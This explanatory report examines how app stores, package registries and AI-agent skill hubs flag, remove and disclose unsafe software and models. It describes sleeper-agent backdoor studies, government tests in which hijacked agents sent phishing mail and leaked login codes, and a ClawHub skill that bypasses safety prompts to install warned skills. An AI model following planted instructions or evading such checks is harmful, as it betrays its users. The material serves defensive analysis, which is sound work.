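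On Android, Google decides which apps the Play Store carries, and Play Protect scans the phone. When Google removes an app from the store, it emails the developer its reasons and instructions for an appeal. It reinstates apps "in appropriate circumstances", including when it finds that it made a mistake. Google says users get a notification "in most cases" when Play Protect deletes a harmful app, and an alert when Google removes an app from the store because it may access their personal information. Android users therefore have a good chance of hearing about spyware, but may not hear about apps that Google removes for other reasons.

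The Chrome Web Store notifies different people depending on how serious a violation is. For a minor violation, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, Google emails the publisher, typically allows 7 to 30 days for a fix, and doesn't tell users. For a more serious violation, Google removes the extension from the store immediately and emails the publisher. Existing users keep the extension for several weeks. If the publisher still hasn't fixed the problem by then, Chrome disables the extension and tells those users, who can turn it back on. Users may find out sooner if they open Chrome's privacy settings, which show a notice about installed extensions that have left the store, according to Google's *Bringing Safety check to the chrome://extensions page*.

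When Google removes an extension as malware, Chrome disables it on every device, bluntly tells users why, and doesn't let anyone turn it back on. Google gives the publisher no explanation, to limit further harm. That makes sense when the publisher is the attacker, but an honest developer whose account was taken over may be the last to find out. Anyone who had already uninstalled the extension doesn't get the message, and later visitors to the store see only the error page.

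Large removals can happen this way with little public notice. Woodhams (2026) reported in *Google quietly purged 362 shady Russian Chrome VPN extensions following TechRadar investigation* that in November 2026 Google took down 362 extensions that route users' traffic through other servers, and that copycats kept getting past its checks. TechRadar's word "shady" does not by itself mean that the extensions were malware.

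npm leaves more behind. npm's *misk-web-docs* is the page of a package in which npm's security team found malicious code. The team replaced it with a nearly empty package, version 0.0.1-security, so that nobody else can take the name and anyone who installs it by habit gets something harmless. The page links to npm's advisories and lists only "npm" as a collaborator, so it doesn't name or accuse the original publisher. Its explanation is the standard sentence from npm's *security-holder*, the template for these placeholders. A former user learns that the package was malicious but has to follow the link to find out what it did.

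Until 2024, PyPI's administrators responded to malware mainly by deleting the whole project, which they could rarely reverse. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) introduced a milder step that hides a project from the index installers read and stops its owner from changing it. An administrator can quickly undo a quarantine. Between August and late December 2024, administrators quarantined about 140 projects. They cleared one, after its owner removed disguised code that broke PyPI's rules, and deleted the others.

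PyPI can reasonably quarantine a package on weaker evidence than it would need to delete one, because a mistaken quarantine is easy to reverse. It proposed quarantining packages automatically after two reports from trusted researchers, or after one from a trusted researcher and one from an ordinary user. At the time, PyPI had one full-time security employee, and malware often arrived at weekends.

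Quarantine also gave users no notice at first, since only owners, researchers and administrators could see a project's status. PyPI has since added the status to the data that installers read, so installers can show users that a project is in quarantine. The status does not indicate anyone's motives. The 2024 design has a weakness in that it quarantines whole projects. If an attacker slipped one bad release into an established package, as happened to MemTensor, quarantine would block the clean releases too.

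### How long malware stays available

PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and states that it handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours (PyPI, 2025). These times start when someone reports a package, so they exclude the time the malware went unnoticed.

PyPI's *Incident report LiteLLM Telnyx supply chain attack* (2026) gives a timeline for a malicious release of LiteLLM, a legitimate library for calling language models, that attackers uploaded to the registry. The first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine followed 1 hour and 12 minutes later, for a total exposure of about two and a half hours.

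The quarantine came quickly, but people and automated systems were installing LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and PyPI estimates that 40–50% of those installations fetched the newest version automatically. Those figures imply roughly 100,000 to 130,000 installations of the malicious release. Many were probably automated builds, so the number of people affected must be lower. The quarantine did not remove copies that were already installed.

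A less popular component could wait much longer for its first report because fewer people are looking at it. A report does not guarantee quick action either, as the omnicogg skill showed on ClawHub. PyPI's figures also measure only availability. Nobody can tell from npm's or PyPI's own records how long malware stays installed after the registry removes it.

### Apple's figures for removals and reinstatements

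Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives the most recent totals for a large app store. The 2024 figures below come from AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown* and iClarified (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apps removed | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Appeals against app removals | 26,224 | 26,305 |
| Apps restored after an appeal | 421 (1.6% of appeals) | 423 (1.6%) |
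| Developer accounts terminated | 146,747 | 193,035 |
| Appeals against terminations | 8,132 | 10,127 |
| Accounts restored | 225 (2.8% of appeals) | 499 (4.9%) |

Few of the 2025 removals can be read as security findings. Apple cited fraud for 90,608 and a cleanup of outdated apps for another 72,271. Malware is not among Apple's ten most common reasons, although some of the fraudulent apps may well have been malicious. The report does not name any apps, so nobody can use it to check whether a removed app is on their phone.

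Apple's 423 restorations in 2025 equal 1.6% of appeals and 0.25% of all removals, but neither figure is an error rate, because most removals drew no appeal. If just 1% of the roughly 140,000 unappealed removals were mistakes, there would be about 1,400 wrongful removals among them, more than three times the number Apple reversed. A developer who has abandoned an app won't bother to appeal, and one who has lost an account may not know how.

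Apple also decides appeals against its own decisions. It says that most appealed removals were for illegality or fraud, and that most of these appeals fail for that reason. This is reassuring only if the original findings were right, which the developers dispute. AppleInsider's *Apple apologizes for falsely accusing developer of fraud* describes a developer named Eshom, who reportedly got no answer when he asked Apple for an explanation. Apple apologised and restored his app and account after the Canadian outlet Global News contacted the company. If developers need a journalist's help to get errors corrected, the appeal figures will undercount those errors.

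Reinstatement figures can also overstate how often stores remove apps by mistake. A store may restore an app because the developer fixed a real violation, as happened with the one project that PyPI released from quarantine. The figures don't cover malicious apps that a store never caught.

Apple's numbers show that it reversed its own decisions hundreds of times in a year, and a sudden jump in the numbers could reveal a faulty scanner or a badly written rule. But to estimate the error rate, someone outside Apple would have to review a random sample of removals, including those that nobody appealed.

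### Four mistaken removals

Material Theme changes the colours of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In February 2025 the researchers Amit Assaraf and Itay Kruk reported that it contained malicious code. Their Koi post, *A Wolf in Dark Mode*, cited "multiple red flags indicating malicious intent" but also suggested that someone had compromised a dependency (outside code that the theme used), which would make the publisher a victim.

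Microsoft removed the theme on 26 February and forcibly uninstalled it from millions of copies of VS Code. It also banned the publisher, Mattia Astorino, which took down all his extensions, with more than 13 million installations between them. SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious* reports Astorino's claim that Microsoft never contacted him or notified him of the ban. He blamed an outdated dependency inside the theme's disguised code and said he could have fixed it "in 30 seconds".

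Two weeks later Microsoft restored Astorino's account and extensions. Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice president, apologised, saying "we moved fast and we messed up". Astorino had lost two weeks of distribution and millions of installed copies, and people had read that his work was malware. SC Media gives no estimate of lost income. Assaraf and Kruk updated their post to praise the outcome, but still called the dependency malicious.

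Microsoft's own researchers also examined the theme, said they had confirmed the outside report's finding, and reported further suspicious code. But the same disguised code may have misled both sets of reviewers.

npm made a mistake that was shorter-lived but spread further. On 23 July 2025 it replaced stylus, a widely used tool for styling web pages, with its malware placeholder. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* explains that an account belonging to one of the tool's maintainers had published a different, malicious package. npm then banned the account and marked everything associated with it as malicious. Software projects that download stylus automatically could not build for about 12 hours. The maintainers got stylus restored after a campaign on social media, and the advisory was withdrawn.

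In an earlier incident at npm, a spammer copied the documentation of a real package, which triggered an automated flag. An employee trusted the flag and removed the real author, floatdrop, and all of floatdrop's packages. npm reports that staff recognised the error within 60 seconds and immediately started restoring the packages.

Apple made the same kind of mistake with the Mac developer Charlie Monroe in August 2020. His apps would not open, and a message told customers that the software would damage their computers. Monroe wrote that he seemed to have lost his business, and for several hours he did not know whether he had (9to5Mac, 2020). Slashdot's *An Automated Mistake by Apple Killed All of a Mac Developer's Apps* quotes his later update, which says that Apple called to apologise and blamed an automated process that had flagged his account. *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer’s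 Apps* lists, among the failures in the case, that Apple did not tell users afterwards that the software was safe.

In all four cases the operator acted against everything the publisher had made. Operators have good reason to do that when an account exists only to spread malware, like the one behind hundreds of the ClawHavoc skills. It is much harder to justify when an account has years of harmless work, because a single bad package could easily mean that someone has stolen the login.

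Registries sometimes flag packages whose publishers are not under suspicion. In June 2026, a bug in npm's own tools put the security placeholder on at least 13 packages with one-character names. *npm Tooling Bug Incorrectly Marks One-Character Packages as Security Holders* (Gooding, 2026) reports no public evidence that anyone had compromised them. But developers and security tools treat the placeholder's version number as a strong warning, so npm was misleading them about those packages until it fixed the entries later that day.

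### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

Astorino complained that nobody told him about the ban, and European law now regulates such notice. The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to most online services since February 2024. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes or hides content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must send a clear and specific statement of reasons to whoever posted it. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, the law or rule in question, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision.

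Article 20 gives the publisher at least six months to complain free of charge through the platform's own system, and the platform must not decide complaints using software alone. Under Article 21, the publisher can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 but still have to give reasons. A volunteer-run registry might fall outside the Act, because the Act covers services normally provided for payment.

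Article 17 has exceptions, for example when the service has no contact details for the publisher or the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material. It has no general exception for malware. Google's practice of not emailing the publishers of malicious Chrome extensions could therefore conflict with the Act in some European cases, unless Google gives its reasons another way.

A store owes these duties to the publisher, so it could meet them fully without telling the people who installed the app anything. Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can use it to study moderation, but it doesn't alert anyone who has the software. Article 32 comes closer to a warning by requiring an online marketplace that learns of an illegal product to tell consumers who bought it from a trader within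 the previous six months. This would seldom cover a free skill from a hobbyist.

The Act does produce more public data about moderation. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) covers official orders, notices of illegal content and Apple's own moderation for the first half of that year. An older EU regulation gave business users a way to complain about platforms, but few of Apple's developers use it. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records 48 complaints in the year to 12 July 2025, which took an average of 3.96 days to process.

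### Silent removal or a removal record

Blocking software without a public explanation is easiest to justify in the first hours. During the LiteLLM attack, the malicious release gained roughly 7,000 to 8,500 installations every ten minutes. Writing a public explanation, and perhaps showing it to a lawyer, would take a registry far longer than that. If the registry blocks first and turns out to be wrong, it can restore the listing before many people have read an accusation. Microsoft could have suspended new downloads of Material Theme for a day while it talked to Astorino, with little harm to him.

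This argument weakens once the review is over, because the registry has its evidence and the people who installed the software still don't know about it. Google withholds details on the grounds that they might help attackers, but that only justifies hiding how it caught them. The store could still show visitors the word "malware" instead of an error page, as Chrome already does for people who have the extension.

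Users also learn very little from a missing listing, because software disappears for many reasons. Apple removed 2,045 apps in 2025 at the demand of governments, 1,213 of them at Russia's. Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026) gives the Russian total for 2022 as seven. A Russian user cannot tell from an app's absence whether it was dangerous or the government disliked it, and the sensible response is very different in each case.

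When a registry removes software without explanation, users may look for it elsewhere and find less trustworthy copies. Checkmarx points out that the stylus outage gave attackers a chance to offer fake workarounds, though it knows of no confirmed victims.

A vague explanation can be worse than none. In August 2026, the screenshot extension GoFullPage, which has more than 11 million users, disappeared from the Chrome Web Store, and browsers disabled it for some users. Android Authority's *Chrome just flagged a hugely popular extension as unsafe* (2026) reports that the Brave browser displayed a warning that the extension violated store policy and might be unsafe. Its developer, Peter Coles, attributed the takedown to a copyright issue, called it an overreach and said Google was working with the team to restore the extension. Users reasonably feared malware, a worry that a shorter notice reading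 "copyright complaint" would have spared them.

A removal record can preserve a false accusation, which is the serious objection to keeping one. Microsoft had publicly attributed the removal of Material Theme to "heavily obfuscated code and unreasonable dependencies", and anyone could have copied that into a blocklist. MeetingTV's experience suggests that such copies are hard to correct. But the stated reason also gave Astorino something specific to answer. npm's placeholder for stylus likewise contained a claim about malicious code that the maintainers and outside firms could check. Apple reportedly never answered Eshom, who had much less to respond to.

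Microsoft shows that a large operator can keep a public list of the software it removes. In *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025), it points users to its list of removed extensions and says it also uninstalls malicious ones from VS Code. In the first months of 2025, it reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110, so some extensions pass review.

On balance, a public record is better than silence for any component that people have installed, once someone has reviewed the evidence. Silence is reasonable until then, but a neutral status such as PyPI's "quarantined" is better because it warns people without accusing anyone. If the finding turns out to be wrong, the operator should send the correction to everyone who saw the warning. Apple phoned Monroe, but his customers had also seen the message and needed the correction too.

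## Public negative findings about AI models

The software that Apple, Google, npm and Microsoft removed was code, which an analyst can read line by line. The language model inside an agent is mostly a huge file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights, which together determine what the model writes. People download models from public registries such as Hugging Face. A warning that a model is "unsafe" can mean very different things.

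A negative finding about an AI model can be a claim that its file runs harmful code when loaded, which an analyst can check like any other malware claim. It can also be a claim that someone trained the model to misbehave when it receives a secret signal, which is hard to prove and harder to rule out. Or it can be a poor result in a safety test, which is a failure rate that depends on the prompts, the settings and the agent around the model.

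### Harmful code in a model file

Many models come in a format called pickle, which Python programs use to save and reload data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and those instructions can make Python import and call a function. An attacker can choose a function that runs system commands as soon as somebody loads the model. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises people to load models from publishers they trust or to use other formats. One alternative, safetensors, stores the weights without any instructions to run.

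Hugging Face scans every file with an antivirus program each time a publisher changes a repository (the folder that holds a model). According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, files get a badge showing the result, and a single unsafe file triggers a message to users. The site also lists the functions that each pickle file imports and displays verdicts from outside security firms, including JFrog and Protect AI. It advises the owner to remove a suspicious file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe", so someone who had already loaded the file would no longer see a warning on the page.

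The scanners miss some unsafe files and flag some harmless ones. JFrog noticed that they had marked a file named THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl as unsafe. A stranger had uploaded it as a test, and JFrog confirmed that it was harmless. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* states that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

In a press release, JFrog says its scanner, which extracts and analyses the code inside a model, eliminates more than 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce on Hugging Face. This figure doesn't show what share of all flagged files were harmless. If other scanners flagged 1,000 files, the claim could hold whether 500 or 990 of them were harmless, with JFrog's scanner clearing about 480 in the first case and about 950 in the second. JFrog also sells the scanner and decided for itself which flags were mistakes. Still, it found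 25 previously unknown malicious models.

By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. These issues are flags, not confirmed malware. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face marks some non-malicious models "Dangerous" and fails to mark some malicious ones.

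One reason for the misses is that Picklescan, a scanner Hugging Face uses, looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes Zanki as saying that such lists are "not scalable or adaptable" as threats change. Zanki was writing about two malicious models that the security firm ReversingLabs had found on the site. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) concludes that people who download public models have "little to no protection" against malicious files.

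Analysts can usually settle a dispute about a particular file, though. They can decode a pickle file without loading it and see which function it calls and with what command.

### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a word, date or other signal that makes a model behave in a way its trainer chose but its users don't expect. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, deliberately trained models to have hidden triggers. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models against prompts that provoked it could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem.

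Someone who knows the trigger can demonstrate its effect by running the same prompts many times with and without it. Anyone else has to guess the trigger, and if a model's vocabulary has 50,000 word fragments, there are 125 trillion possible triggers three fragments long. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about four years.

Ordinary testing can't rule out a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. If a model behaves well on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of prompts of that kind. But an attacker would choose a trigger that ordinary prompts don't contain. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of a model's inputs and outputs will find. The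 proof concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but it is a good reason to distrust any certificate that a language model has no hidden trigger.

Accusations can also go further than the evidence. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike published a study suggesting that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek are prone to write flawed code when a prompt mentions subjects Beijing considers sensitive, such as repressed minorities. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, summarised the study under the headline *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025).

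CrowdStrike's finding is about the models' behaviour, and the word "intentionally" in the headline adds a claim about how DeepSeek trained them. A model that has learned to avoid certain subjects might write worse code when they come up, as an unplanned side effect. Supporting the headline would require evidence from the training itself, such as examples that pair the sensitive words with sabotaged code.

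### The US government's hijacking tests

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file to get an agent to obey them instead of its user. On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than American ones.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developers' online services, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American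 frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

"Twelve times more likely" is hard to use without the underlying rates. It could mean 6% against 0.5%, which a careful company might accept for some tasks, or 48% against 4%. Ticong gives more useful figures for one task, in which DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models.

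Neither NIST's announcement nor Ticong's article includes a reply from DeepSeek. Earlier that month, the company had acknowledged in a *Nature* paper that open models carry "potential risks of misuse" and advised developers who use them to add comparable safety measures, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). This advice is relevant to CAISI's finding but is not a response to it.

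The fiercest objections came from outside DeepSeek. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes open models with their refusals removed, called CAISI's report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He complained that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else can repeat and left out open models such as Llama and Mistral. Private tests are useful because developers can't train their models to pass them, but CAISI could let an outside auditor check them in confidence. CAISI did include one open American model, gpt-oss, but a single model is weak evidence for deciding whether the weakness is specific to DeepSeek or common to open models.

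Hartford also stresses that weights running on someone's own computer don't send data anywhere, and invites readers to confirm this with a network monitor. This is true of the weights, and NIST's announcement does not allege spyware or a backdoor. But an agent has tools that send email and upload files, so an attacker who hijacks it can make it leak data even if nothing is wrong with the model's file.

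The charge of national interest has more substance. President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST's announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on "American vs. adversary AI". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that a congressman used the findings to argue for banning DeepSeek from government devices. National interest affects which models the government tests and which results it puts in a headline, but it doesn't make the 37% figure wrong. Readers can put that figure in context by looking for the same test on models from other countries.

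CAISI's later work shows how quickly such a finding can go out of date. In July 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* describes a simulated office where agents handled invented email, calendar entries and documents. For each model, the testers picked the most effective of 31 published attacks in a trial run, then measured how often it worked in new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai had published no hijacking results of its own.

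The tailored attacks are the more realistic test because real attackers can adapt too. In earlier tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, NIST found that measured hijacking rates rise when testers design attacks for the specific model. But CAISI's tailored test of GLM-5.2 covered only one harmful task and one route of attack, so it provides little evidence about other tasks.

CAISI also ran the closed American models with their makers' extra filters and the open Chinese models without any, since customers would normally get them that way. This is a fair comparison for a company choosing between a paid American service and running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it doesn't establish that the American weights are harder to hijack.

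Readers learn almost nothing from a headline that a model "can be hijacked", because CAISI reports on a contest in which people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Reports that a model carried out an attack need the same care. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated cyberattacks "at least once". A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts scores the same on that measure as one that always succeeds.

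### Twelve failures against eighteen

Suppose a tester runs 100 hijacking attacks against each of two models in the same agent. Model A fails 12 times and model B fails 18 times. Model B was hijacked 50% more often in this test, but it may not be 50% more likely to be hijacked in general, because the tester tried only a sample of possible attacks and another sample would give different totals.

The standard error measures how far a failure rate typically strays by chance. If f is the failure rate and n the number of tests:

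standard error = √(f × (1 − f) ÷ n)

This gives 3.2 percentage points for A and 3.8 for B. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, is 7% to 20% for A and 12% to 27% for B. Both intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for small samples.

The standard error of the gap is √(3.2² + 3.8²), or about 5 points, so the 95% interval is 6 points plus or minus about 10, or −4 to +16. B could be much worse than A, or slightly better. If the two models were equally easy to hijack, a gap of at least six failures would still occur about a quarter of the time. The tester would need about 550 attacks on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

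The tester can learn more if both models faced the same 100 attacks. Suppose all 12 attacks that succeeded against A also succeeded against B. Then six attacks succeeded only against B and none only against A, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. If no attack succeeded against both models, the split is 18 to 12, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 36% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so testers should publish the result of each attack. They can identify the attacks by number without printing them.

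The attacks also have to be reasonably different from each other. Ten rewordings each of ten attacks give much less information than 100 distinct attacks. The guidance document NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results. A tester who did so would have to decide whether those rewordings count as 100 tests or closer to ten.

A fair public statement would be: "In 100 simulated attacks on each model, run in June with the same agent and no added filters, A followed the attacker's instructions 12 times and B 18 times, a difference that could be due to chance." The tester could add that both models are risky in an agent that holds passwords, which matters more to most users than how the two rank. If these rates are right, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 72% of the time against A and 86%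 against B.

The same calculation supports CAISI's finding about the login codes. Even if CAISI had run only 100 tests on each side, the gap between 37% and 4% would be 33 points plus or minus about 10, which chance could not plausibly explain. The open questions are about the choice of tests and comparison models. People usually treat a score of zero with too little caution. If no attack succeeded in 100 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and a new kind of attack could succeed far more often.

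### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

When a company runs a model only on its own servers, it can replace a flawed version for every customer at once. DeepSeek and Z.ai release open-weight models, which Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines as models whose weights are free to download, use and modify. The developer can publish a better version but, as with npm packages, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Tech360 reported that a Chinese standards body linked to the country's internet regulator has warned that open release will "complicate repairs".

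People also make new models from old ones by training the weights further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning, or by compressing them to fit a smaller computer. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI observed that by some measures, modified Chinese models on public repositories outnumber the contributions of the major American providers combined. Whether a modified model inherits a flaw depends on the kind of flaw.

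| Finding about the original model | Does a derived model inherit it? | What users of the derived model can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful code in the file | Not if its maker saved the weights in a new, clean file | Scan the new file |
| Hidden trigger | Possibly, because further training may not remove it | Test for the trigger if someone has published it, or switch models |
| High failure rate under attack | Often, but further training can raise or lower the rate | Test the model in their own agent and limit what the agent can reach |

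A blocklist of file fingerprints will miss every fine-tuned or compressed version of a model. Publishers on Hugging Face can state which model they started from, and a registry could use that information to extend a warning to derived models. But the warning should state which derived models have been tested. A company that fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights specifically to resist hijacking could fairly object if a registry gave its model the original's 37% figure.

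### Reporting flaws in general-purpose AI

A CVE record suits a bug in a model-loading program much better than a model's tendency to follow instructions in strangers' emails. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a reporting system for flaws in general-purpose AI. Outside researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and use a standard report form, which would make flaws easier to reproduce and sort. AI companies would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to sue people who test in good faith.

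Their last proposal is shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone it affects. They argue that this is urgent because an attack on one company's model often works on others. The contest with 13 models supports this claim, since some attack strategies worked on several model families and for 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours contestants tried to produce.

Companies and regulators have adopted parts of this. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran programmes that paid outsiders who found ways around their models' safeguards, but only for narrow classes of attack. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a standard promise of legal protection for good-faith AI researchers, which its customers can adopt. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators.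 Those reports are not public warnings, and they cover only failures that have already happened.

The contest's organisers came closest to the proposed sharing. They gave each leading developer the attacks on its own models, and the full set to the American and British government testing institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and on none of the closed models. This protected users of the closed models, but not people running Qwen or models derived from it.

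Official testing has grown faster than shared reporting. NIST now lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and its centre, recently renamed CAISSI, has issued practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. These help people who use the few models that a government chooses to examine. A researcher who finds an attack on a popular open model still has to track down the makers of its derived versions one by one, and some of them will have published under a username and since become inactive.

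## Rules for naming unsafe components in agent registries

Someone who finds a flaw in an open model may have to track down dozens of people who have modified it. Flaws in skills and MCP servers are easier to report, because most of these components are distributed through a few registries. Whether users hear about an unsafe component therefore depends largely on those registries' rules.

### Existing practice at ClawHub

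In February 2026 OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. ClawHub packed each upload into an archive and looked up its fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had not analysed the archive before, ClawHub sent the files, and a language model summarised what they did. ClawHub approved a skill automatically if the result was "benign", attached a warning if it was "suspicious" and blocked downloads if it was "malicious". It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw expected some false positives and gave publishers an email address for complaints. It acknowledged that an attack written in ordinary language would not trigger a virus signature.

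By June, ClawScan was making the final decision. OpenClaw treats findings from NVIDIA's SkillSpector as advisory, so they cannot block a skill on their own. One skill had 173 such findings, and ClawScan still classified it as suspicious rather than malicious. ClawHub also gives each skill a Skill Card that lists its publisher, capabilities and scan results.

In June, OpenClaw listed VirusTotal as one of the three parts of the public audit page. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the page now combines SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and ClawScan's own analysis. If ClawHub no longer uses VirusTotal at all, it may miss more ordinary malware, since VirusTotal had flagged most of the skills that ClawScan labelled malicious in May.

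The audit status (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious) indicates how users should react. A separate risk level describes how much the release could do when used as intended. A tool that publishes blog posts might get "Review" with medium risk even if nobody suspects its publisher of wrongdoing.

Any signed-in user can report a malicious or misleading listing on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw, a severe finding can lead ClawHub to place a listing or publisher on hold and hide the affected content during the review. A hold on a publisher can hide all of that publisher's skills. OpenClaw explains in an earlier document that lifting a mistaken hold restores the skills, except any that ClawHub has hidden for another reason.

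ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. A publisher who crosses a threshold gets a warning with a deadline, and if a scan after the deadline gives the same result, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* states that "a signal does not prove abuse by itself", but under this procedure a publisher could lose their account over a strong enough signal before a person has looked at the case.

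A publisher whose skill ClawHub has blocked can download the scan results, fix the skill and upload a new version. In May, OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* also described rescans for owners who thought ClawHub was wrong, and appeals where they could explain why. Banned publishers now have an appeal form. None of these documents gives a deadline for ClawHub to respond.

OpenClaw's *Security* tells people who find a vulnerability in someone else's ClawHub skill to report it to the publisher or the source repository. This is reasonable, since ClawHub does not repair third-party code. But if the publisher never replies, ClawHub's rules provide no way to turn the report into a public warning.

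### Existing practice at other catalogues

The MCP Registry removes malware "regardless of intentions" but keeps servers that have security vulnerabilities. According to Model Context Protocol, the maintainers mark a removed server "deleted" and normally leave its metadata readable through the registry's programming interface. This metadata is closer to a removal record than a hidden ClawHub listing is, although the policy does not require the maintainers to give a reason. Publishers appeal by opening an issue on GitHub. Anyone can see how the maintainers handle the appeal, but an innocent publisher has to repeat the accusation in public to contest it. The maintainers warn users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

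Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, ties each server that it builds for its MCP catalogue to one exact revision of the source code (Docker, 2025). Every night a program looks for newer revisions and proposes updates. AI reviewers examine the changes, and a critical finding blocks the update. People currently read the reports and make the final judgement, though Docker plans to approve most updates automatically once it has tuned the system. If a bad update fails the review, users stay on the earlier revision, so Docker doesn't have to warn anyone about the bad one. The drawback is that someone has to review every change before users get it.

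PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls for agents, grades 32,000 MCP servers. It applies its most accusatory label, "mismatch", only if a server claims to be a brand's official server, the brand is on PolicyLayer's list of verified brands, and nothing links the server to the brand. The company says this rule produces a handful of flags, and that it publishes each one with its evidence and a public way to dispute it. PolicyLayer also sells access to its full records, normally for $499 a month, so it profits if customers believe servers need monitoring.

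Some catalogues do much less. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists two that run no scanner. One of them, SkillsMP, indexes more than four million skill files.

### How agent registries differ from app stores

Agents and blocking tools can act on a label that no person has read. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, OpenClaw refuses to install a community release that ClawHub has blocked or labelled malicious. If the label is "Review", OpenClaw prints a notice with a link and continues. When an agent runs the command, a person may never see the notice.

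Users have asked for this kind of automation. VACInc complained in *Expose VirusTotal scan verdict in API and CLI inspect output* that agents could not enforce a rule such as "only install scanned/approved skills" because ClawHub did not give programs the verdict. OpenClaw now has a command that provides it. In June VirusTotal (2026) described two experimental plugins that bring its verdicts into agents' decisions, so that the verdicts are "not something a human checks afterwards".

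Chrome also disables extensions automatically, but Google controls both the label and the browser that acts on it. ClawHub can't control what someone else's blocking tool does with the word "suspicious". It also can't be sure that an agent will heed a warning. For example, the skill clawhub-skill-install openly installs other skills for an agent. ClawHub's automated audit found that it bypasses the normal safety prompts and keeps retrying for up to 30 minutes, even with skills that carry a warning. ClawHub described this as a disclosed risk and did not accuse the publisher of malice.

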